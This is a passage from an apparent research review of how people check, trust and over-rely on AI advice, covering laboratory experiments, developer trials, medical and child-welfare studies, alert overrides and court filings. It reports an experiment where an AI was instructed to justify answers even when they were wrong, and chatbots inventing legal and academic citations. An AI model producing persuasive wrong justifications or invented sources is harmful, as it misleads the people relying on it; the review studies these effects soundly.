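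Each person did three versions of the task. They saw the blocks directly in the easiest version, only through cameras in the middle one, and through cameras with inverted images in the hardest. People trusted the robot more after the hardest version than after the easiest, both on a questionnaire (p = .049) and on a measure adapted from an economic game (p = .021).

Guo and colleagues suggest that people under high load left the robot alone more often because they doubted their own steering. This is plausible, since people took about seven times as long as the robot to complete a step in the hardest version. But the paper doesn't report how often people took over, so it is evidence of a change in trust, not in reliance.

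Feeling overloaded also had a different effect on trust from doing the harder task. In the hardest version, people whose self-rated workload rose more tended to gain less trust in the robot. A hard task may make a competent robot look good by comparison, while the strain of the task may make working with the robot less pleasant.

The published average trust rating for each separate question is a multiple of one-eleventh, such as 5.0909 or 4.8182. These averages could come from whole-number ratings by 11 people but not by 54, so it is unclear how many people they describe.

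### Does an error-prone adviser make work harder?

In Lijo's model of checking, people who know an adviser's error rate spend longer checking when the rate is higher, so a worse adviser should mean more work for anyone who checks. But people who ignore a bad adviser work about as hard as they would alone, and people who accept all the advice do hardly any work, so a workload score is difficult to interpret unless researchers also record whether people checked, ignored or accepted the advice.

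In *Measuring Human Trust in a Virtual Assistant Using Physiological Sensing in Virtual Reality* (Gupta and colleagues, 2020), people searched for objects in virtual reality while a voice assistant gave them directions. The researchers varied how accurate the assistant was and how much else people had to do. They measured people's brain activity, sweating and heart rhythm, asked them about mental effort and trust, and tracked whether they turned their heads the way the assistant told them to.

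They concluded that accuracy and workload both play an important part in how trust forms, but this doesn't establish that errors alone made the search more demanding. Bodily signals can't establish that by themselves, because sweating and heart rhythm also change with annoyance or surprise. Ahmad and colleagues measured pupils and found no clear overall effect of a robot's error rate, but they tested too few people to resolve the question.

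A system that rarely fails can be demanding because somebody has to keep watching it. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews research on people who watch a display for long periods and wait for a rare signal. They rated their mental workload as high and reported stress, and measurements of blood flow in the brain also suggested that the task used up mental resources. Researchers had often assumed that such work was undemanding and that performance declined because people were bored.

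Much of this research used simple signals rather than machines that give advice, but supervising a reliable system is a similar job. When a system fails less often, the supervisor has fewer failures to fix but must watch for just as long. People can avoid the strain by watching less, as those in the flight simulator did when they had other tasks. A low workload score may therefore mean that a system is easy to supervise or that people are barely supervising it.

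Even correct help can make a task harder if it is given in an awkward form. In *Human and Robot Assistance for Cognitive Load in Younger and Older Adults*, Varrasi, Vagnetti and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 30 younger adults (average age 35) and 30 older adults (average age 72). Participants got a sheet with 26 numbers and 26 letters scattered across it. When working alone, they had to connect numbers and letters in reverse order, starting with 26 and Z. In the other rounds, a small humanoid robot or a person read out the pairs to connect.

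The helper gave one pair at a time, then two to four pairs at once, then five to seven, and never repeated a pair. The table shows averages across both age groups.

| | Correct pairs (out of 26) | Time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.4 | 405 s | 49.2 |
| Robot, one pair at a time | 24.4 | 364 s | 40.9 |
| Person, one pair at a time | 25.7 | 332 s | 40.3 |
| Robot, two to four pairs | 16.0 | 342 s | 58.3 |
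| Person, two to four pairs | 18.4 | 362 s | 57.1 |
| Robot, five to seven pairs | 9.0 | 251 s | 66.2 |
| Person, five to seven pairs | 8.2 | 246 s | 68.5 |

Performance depended far more on how many pairs the helper read out at once than on who read them. Varrasi and colleagues write in their abstract that both kinds of help improved performance compared with working alone, but average accuracy improved only when the helper gave one pair at a time. With more pairs at once, people had to remember them and were less accurate than when they worked alone. They always worked alone first and received the longer lists last, so practice and tiredness could have affected these comparisons.

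Older adults found the robot harder to work with than the person. They connected about 1.5 fewer pairs correctly with the robot and rated their workload 3.3 points higher. Younger adults rated the two helpers about the same. Both helpers followed the same script and no participant had used such a robot before, so the difference probably came from the robot's voice, pacing or unfamiliarity.

The stress hormone cortisol also rose in older adults' saliva after they worked with the robot, but not after they worked with the person. This fits the ratings, but the rise is hard to interpret because of the timing. Cortisol typically peaks 20 to 40 minutes after stress begins, and three rounds with one helper took only about 16 minutes, so some of the response to the first helper could have appeared while people worked with the second. Varrasi and colleagues varied which helper came first, which should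 have balanced out this effect on average.

The robot's error rate was the same throughout, so these results concern the effort of receiving help, not the effort of coping with mistakes. They show that two equally accurate advisers can place different demands on the same person.

### Making answers easier to check

If checking takes effort, making it easier should help people catch more mistakes. In Lijo's model, a worker who can find errors twice as fast spends less time on each draft and still lets fewer errors through.

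Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Earlier experiments had often found that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, which some researchers blamed on fixed biases in human thinking. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI system that sometimes named the wrong one.

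Some explanations showed the AI's route through the maze so that people could check it. These explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where people could easily trace the route themselves. Explanations helped more when they took less effort to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

The maze experiments suggest that a higher reward can reduce over-reliance without added feedback, whereas the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback. But mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall. An explanation of a medical diagnosis or a forecast rarely lets people check the advice so conclusively.

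Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking an AI system's answers. The system had extracted facts, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. The 162 participants judged whether each of 15 answers was right. The researchers had replaced some right answers with plausible false ones, so on average 30% were wrong.

A third of the participants could open the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to a standard search method. The rest saw an explanation written by an AI model. The last two rows of the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

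| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The paragraphs had roughly the effects the model predicts. People worked faster, felt less strain and seem to have accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. But they also rejected more right answers, a mistake the model does not include. They accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones, both with the whole article and with the paragraphs, so the paragraphs let them judge about as well in less time but made them somewhat more inclined to reject answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs did not contain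 enough evidence to confirm them.

The AI explanations were even quicker, but the gap fell to 39 points. They made it easier to reach a decision but not to check whether the answer was true. This problem is hard to see in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .08).

It would be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. Irons and colleagues told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether the answer was right, but they had instructed the model to justify it. Its explanations sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong, but often they argued for the wrong answer. People in this group also couldn't open the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against.

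If people kept responding in the same way, AI explanations would lead to the highest share of correct judgements when fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong. At an error rate of 3%, people would judge about 96% of answers correctly with the explanations and 90% with the whole article. But they would accept more than twice as many wrong answers with the explanations as with the article, so the explanations are a poor choice if people are there mainly to catch errors.

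Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. Three paragraphs may also leave out evidence that is spread across an article, but the lower accuracy of people who saw them was not significant on these answers after correction for multiple tests.

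The explanations also raised people's trust in the system that had produced the answers. People with AI explanations rated it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the whole article, although its answers were equally accurate. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, so a questionnaire about the explanations alone would have missed the difference.

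### More agreement without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows that a feature can raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong. In this 2026 experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 cars, and an AI system that was right 75% of the time gave its verdict on each one.

One group saw only the overall verdict. A second also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

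Let *x* be the share of right advice that people follow and *y* the share of wrong advice that they reject. Because the adviser is right on three-quarters of the cars, their accuracy is

0.75*x* + 0.25*y*

People who saw only the verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice:

0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%

People who saw everything followed 77.4% of the right advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice:

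0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

Accuracy rose by about five percentage points, although people caught fewer of the adviser's errors. They followed right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, or 9.3 points more often overall. If they had followed right and wrong advice alike 9.3 points more often, their accuracy would have risen by 4.7 points. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from agreeing with the adviser more often.

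The fuller display would lower people's accuracy if the adviser were right less than about 47% of the time and people changed their behaviour in the same way. In the experiment, the adviser was right 75% of the time, and people in every group would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

For cars on which the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing the partial verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed.

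People seem to have taken agreement between the partial verdicts as a sign that the adviser was right. It wasn't one in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the adviser was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same AI model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants received no feedback and couldn't have found this out. Their response was a reasonable guess, since two sources that agree outside the experiment are often right.

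#### Persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also found that explanations made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, now an old model. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

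People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = .03). Extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly have this effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language made people suspicious. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44).

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that the explanations had raised agreement with wrong predictions about as much as with right ones, and in some cases more, so the extra agreement had not helped. The explanations used the same facts that people could already see in the table, so they offered little new evidence about whether a prediction was right.

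Participants learned the correct answer after each of their twenty decisions, but this feedback apparently did not teach them which of the adviser's predictions to doubt. The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that feedback can teach people which adviser to trust. Here everyone had the same moderately accurate adviser, so they needed to judge its individual predictions.

Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide. Timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the delay did not come from reading a longer text as it appeared. People may have spent the extra time rereading the explanation or wondering whether to believe it, but taking longer did not make them more accurate.

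#### Marking what the AI is unsure about

An adviser could instead point out where it is most likely to be wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions. An AI model had answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. People could open the links in its answers or search the web before deciding whether to agree.

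One group saw answers with no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. The fourth saw a red background behind individual words that the model had generated with lower confidence.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
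| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the display that marked single words significantly increased agreement. It raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six percentage points. Half of the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

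When each step had a score, people agreed with the AI about as often as they did without the scores, but they searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34% and opened fewer links. They were also less confident in their own answers. Seeing the argument laid out may have felt like checking it. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool had already summarised all the key information.

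Less checking didn't clearly make participants' answers worse, which suggests that searching the web had not helped much on these questions. Similarly, in Yazan and colleagues' study, visits to ordinary web pages were not associated with higher accuracy. When checking rarely finds the AI's errors, people who skip it lose little accuracy, but they also get no better at judging the AI.

The displays may have carried too little information. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and a model's uncertainty about a word can reflect a choice between two phrasings rather than uncertainty about the fact. Villavicencio and colleagues used common methods for estimating uncertainty and did not select answers for which these worked well, so the experiment tests the displays as they are likely to work in practice. A display that marked wrong answers more accurately might have led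 to better decisions.

These results support the prediction that easier checking reduces missed errors, but only in some cases. The prediction was right when people could see whether a path ran through a wall, and partly right when they could compare an answer with the relevant paragraphs. It was wrong when a feature made it easier for people to feel sure without giving them much evidence about the answer itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies on inaccurate AI answers and reaches a similar conclusion. Sources and noticeable inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

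The review also points out that most studies record whether people relied on an answer, but far fewer record whether they doubted or checked it. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether people accepted a wrong answer because they didn't check it or because they checked and missed the error. The remedies differ, since people who don't check may need a reason to, while those who miss the error need better evidence.

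### Making people think before they accept

If people don't check AI advice on their own, designers can add a step that makes them reason about a decision before they can accept the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this approach, called "cognitive forcing", reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people tended to dislike the versions that worked best, which makes those versions hard to use in everyday products.

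Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried the method on longer work. They gave 214 people an AI system's plan and a draft based on it for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers counted someone as over-relying if they accepted work containing an error.

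The group that looked for assumptions over-relied the least, but the difference was significant only against the group that considered what might go wrong, which over-relied the most (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so these simple comparisons don't show that either exercise reduced over-reliance compared with no exercise.

A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, seems to contradict the first. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of an accurate judgement were 0.45 times those of the control group.

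The second analysis most likely counted errors as successes. It ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw results. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although people did worse on them. If the analysis did swap the two, looking for assumptions roughly doubled the odds of an accurate judgement compared with the control group, which is stronger support for the exercise than the simple comparisons provide. Only the original data could confirm this.

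Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the group that looked for assumptions. They attribute the uneven group sizes to dropouts. If less patient people were more likely to leave when given an extra exercise, those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with.

Average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .39). The exercises may have been light enough to use at work, or they may have taken little effort compared with reading drafts of up to 651 words. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone. People rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, although the group that did it accepted the most faulty work. Designers who choose between such exercises by user preference could therefore pick the less effective one.

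A general warning requires much less effort from people, but it also seems less effective. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. The message applies equally to every answer, so it gives no reason to doubt one more than another. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail look more promising. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on three kinds of task, they helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

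## Field experiments, deployed systems and surveys

Someone who follows wrong advice in a laboratory puzzle usually loses a few cents at most. At work, a wrong answer can harm a patient or a client, and people have colleagues, deadlines and habits that most experiments leave out. But researchers can seldom set the adviser's error rate in a real workplace, and often nobody knows the right answer. Many workplace studies therefore show what people did with the advice, but not whether it was the right choice.

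### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

In the economic model by Athey and colleagues, employees put in less effort as an AI system improves. Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. They earned their usual rate, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known.

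Recruiters worked either alone or with an AI system that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and the instructions stated which. They learned whether they had been right on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with the AI's recommendation. The results below cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The results for each AI system combine the average for recruiters without AI with that system's estimated effect.

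| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20.2 s | 30.2 s | 18.8 s | 18.8 s |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI, while the two better systems, including the 85% AI, made no clear difference to time. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort falls from its level without AI, so the model predicts that people work harder with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, but not that they work harder than they would alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI did not click on significantly more sections of each application. They may have spent the extra time weighing the recommendation against what they had already read.

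Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the worse AI. On the interview decision, the difference was one percentage point, well within chance (p = .52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence. That score averaged about 7.4 with the 75% accurate AI and 7.2 with the 85% accurate AI (p = .06, or .05 after further adjustments). A safer conclusion is that recruiters gained nothing detectable from an AI that was ten percentage points more accurate. The data are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about two percentage points.

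Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the same figures differently, concluding that recruiters overruled the AI too often. If they had always followed the 85% AI, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. Both readings could be true, because a recruiter who glances at an application and then rejects good advice has put in little effort and still relied too little on the AI.

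Collins also points out that the instructions described the 85% AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as having performed "well" with "some". Recruiters may have responded to these words instead of the percentages. They had little chance of learning the difference from practice, since in eight recommendations the 85% AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the 75% AI would make two.

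The reported 53% agreement rate between recruiters and the 75% AI is also hard to believe. Since these recruiters were right 75.4% of the time, it implies that they rejected about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 52% for recruiters with the 85% AI. Yet recruiters working alone got 28% of applications wrong, and according to the instructions, the AI made its mistakes on close calls, where people would presumably struggle too. Recruiters who ignored the 75% AI completely would have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their errors were independent of the AI's. The results for time and accuracy don't depend on the agreement rate, but the large drop in agreement from the 85% AI to the 75% AI needs confirmation.

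Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75% AI mainly to experienced recruiters. It raised their accuracy by 3.1 points and that of less experienced recruiters by 0.4 points, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed. The near-perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less (10.9 points against 16.8). This would fit the idea that they overrule advice more readily, but the difference could also be due to chance.

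### Consultants with a task that the AI did badly

Unlike the recruiters, who knew roughly how often their AI was wrong, people who use a general chatbot usually don't know its error rate, which can change sharply from one task to the next. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied this with management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers chose some tasks that the model did well and one business problem that looked similar but the model handled badly.

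GPT-4 improved consultants' performance by as much as 40% on the tasks that suited it, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*. On the task that did not suit it, consultants with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Lijo, whose model of checking is described in the theory section, gives each group's results on that task.

| | Right answers | Average time |
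|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min |

Consultants who also received an overview of how to write prompts for GPT-4 were the fastest and the least accurate. The overview may have made them more willing to use the model without teaching them where it fails.

Whether the saved time was worth the extra mistakes depends on how long a mistake takes to put right. The consultants with the overview saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more mistakes per 100 people, so they came out ahead only if a mistake wasted less than about 47 minutes later:

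11.5 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47

For the consultants with GPT-4 alone, the break-even point is about 49 minutes, and a wrong recommendation to a real client would usually waste far more time than that.

The researchers assigned GPT-4 at random, so they can attribute the drop in accuracy to it. But they picked the task because the model would fail at it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. It also doesn't show why the consultants accepted the wrong answers. Lijo notes that they may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or seen little reason to check in an experiment where no client would suffer. A study could separate these explanations by telling some consultants the model's error rate on the task, or by varying the consequences of a mistake for them.

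### Developers working on their own projects

Software developers get faster feedback than consultants because faulty code often fails when they run it, but they still have to read and repair the AI's code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 to test how this affects the time developers take. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

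Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed that AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. The result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code, and it provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026.

In October 2026, Lijo re-analysed METR's data and exactly reproduced the 19% slowdown, which is the proportional change on a typical task. Measured by total hours, which gives long tasks more weight, the slowdown was 24%. The tasks with AI happened to be longer, and without adjusting for this the slowdown in total hours was 34%. With a stricter method for small samples, the interval around the 19% figure just includes zero.

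AI could have slowed developers on average and still sped up most tasks. Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates from the data that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. After review, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes correcting work done with AI, compared with 9.7 minutes for work done without it. They may have missed more errors when they used AI, or the difference could be due to chance.

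METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

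In METR's later trial, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These estimates probably understate the benefit, because the trial missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while the AI was busy, so their recorded times are unreliable.

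The developers' refusals are evidence of reliance because they show that people value the tools highly. However, people in the first trial also thought well of tools that were slowing them down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that compared a newer AI, Claude Fable 5, with an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI help. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the two and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

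A better AI clearly helped people in this pilot, but it gave the recruiters no detectable benefit. One likely reason is that anyone can time a program to see whether a change sped it up, while the recruiters got no feedback on the applications that counted. The newer model can also do things the older one can't, so the two differ in more than their error rates. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the results can't show how much faster AI made them.

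#### Who does the checking

In companies, a colleague often reviews code before it is used, so time that AI saves the programmer can become extra work for the reviewer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

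After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long tasks largely on their own, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code for review. But reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of submissions. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

One would expect this if writers pass on work with more faults and reviewers catch many of them. The records can't confirm this directly, because they don't show which faults were in the code or how many got through review. Firms also chose when to adopt the tools. Chen and Stratton assume that early and late adopters would have developed in similar ways without the tools, partly because legal and security approval takes longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to their growth.

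### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can't ethically give doctors false advice about real patients, so they use written cases or old scans. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. They split the doctors into two groups. Both groups could consult advice from a chatbot, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

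Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The training evidently did not protect the doctors from wrong advice, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

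The study compared doctors given good advice with doctors given bad advice, and no group worked without advice. The 28-point difference therefore combines the benefit of the good advice with the mistakes that the bad advice caused.

In an earlier experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

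AI advice doesn't always make doctors faster or less careful. Lijo cites a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to a language model spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without it, and scored 6.5 points higher for their reasoning.

### Wrong risk scores in child-welfare screening

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study wrong advice about real families. When someone calls the county's child-abuse hotline, a screener decides whether the report needs an investigation. Since 2016, the screener has also seen a statistical model's estimate of the risk to the child, a score from 1 to 20 based on public records. The fault fed the model some incorrect data, so it showed wrong scores for some families, and the screeners did not know.

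De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. They found that screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

In many laboratory experiments, by contrast, people accepted most of an adviser's mistakes. The main difference may be what other information people had. Screeners heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, neither of which depended on the faulty calculation. People in the puzzle and film experiments often had little more than a hunch.

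Screeners could have overruled a wrong score without noticing the error. Suppose a screener rates the danger at 4 out of 20, averages this with the score, and calls for an investigation if the result is above 12. If a fault raises the score from 6 to 16, the average rises from 5 to 10, which still isn't enough. This counts as overruling a high score, even though the screener gave it the same weight as any other. People who combine a score with good information of their own will follow it less often when it is wrong, even if they don't notice the error.

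The study has two limitations as evidence about error rates. First, researchers did not choose which families received a wrong score, so these families may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the decision. Second, "wrong" here means different from the score the model should have shown. Even the score it should have shown can be inaccurate for a particular child, and the fault provides no evidence about how screeners handle that more common kind of error.

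*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined the same tool and found that senior screeners called for an investigation more often than junior and temporary staff did when the reports had the same characteristics and scores. An average rate of following the tool therefore doesn't show these differences, and a change in staff could alter it even if the tool stayed the same.

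In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of what caseworkers said to each other, which decision records leave out. They found that staff paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. This can be sensible, because a middling score gives little reason to change one's mind. But the transcripts show only the reasons people voiced, and a score may influence someone who never mentions it.

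### Alerts that people override

In laboratory experiments, frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in records of 495 real alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft on course to pass too close together. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

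Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored more of the true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded, so a low response rate alone does not show that false alarms had made them careless.

Controllers constantly watch the aircraft on their own screens, so they can judge most alerts at a glance. In the laboratory studies, people often had to leave another task to find out whether an alarm was true. The result may therefore not apply to jobs where checking an alarm takes real effort. The centres differed in traffic and staff as well as in false alerts, so the comparison between them is weaker than an experiment.

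Doctors often override medication alerts, which are software warnings that, for example, a drug may interact with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Many of these alerts are technically correct but clinically useless, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean under-reliance. For example, the software may warn about an allergy to a drug the patient has taken for years without harm. To measure under-reliance, someone has to review the cases and decide whether the doctor should have followed each alert.

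Nanji and colleagues (2014) did this in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*. Doctors overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. If that share holds for all the overrides, doctors wrongly rejected about a quarter of all alerts:

0.526 × 0.47 ≈ 0.25

Reviewers agreed with 92% of doctors' overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of their overrides of alerts about patients' kidney function. Doctors overrode both types in more than three-quarters of cases, so comparing override rates alone would have missed this difference. To reduce overrides, a hospital could remove many allergy alerts with little risk, but it would need to find out why doctors reject the kidney alerts.

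The review covered only alerts that doctors overrode, so it can't show how often they accepted an alert they should have rejected, for instance by withholding a drug that the patient needed. Such records contain little evidence of over-reliance because nobody investigates an alert that a doctor obeyed.

### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases or research papers. A reader can usually find out within minutes whether a source exists, so an invented one in a finished document is good evidence that nobody checked that citation. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI.

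We can tell from these counts that unchecked use happens, but not how common it is. The number of known cases depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain an invented source, and how often somebody notices. If lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 1% contain an invented source, and opponents or judges notice half of these, there will be 500 known cases. A million documents with a rate of 0.1% would also give 500 if half were noticed. The count can also rise because judges look more closely, even if lawyers have become more careful.

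*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented. The peer reviewers also missed these references. They may have been looking at the argument and assumed that the authors had checked their sources.

Reviewers may also have had too little time. Naito describes evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This matches the laboratory finding that people with more to do check less, and it comes from experienced professionals whose decisions have legal force. However, the evidence is about patent applications in general, not advice from AI.

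### What people report about their own checking

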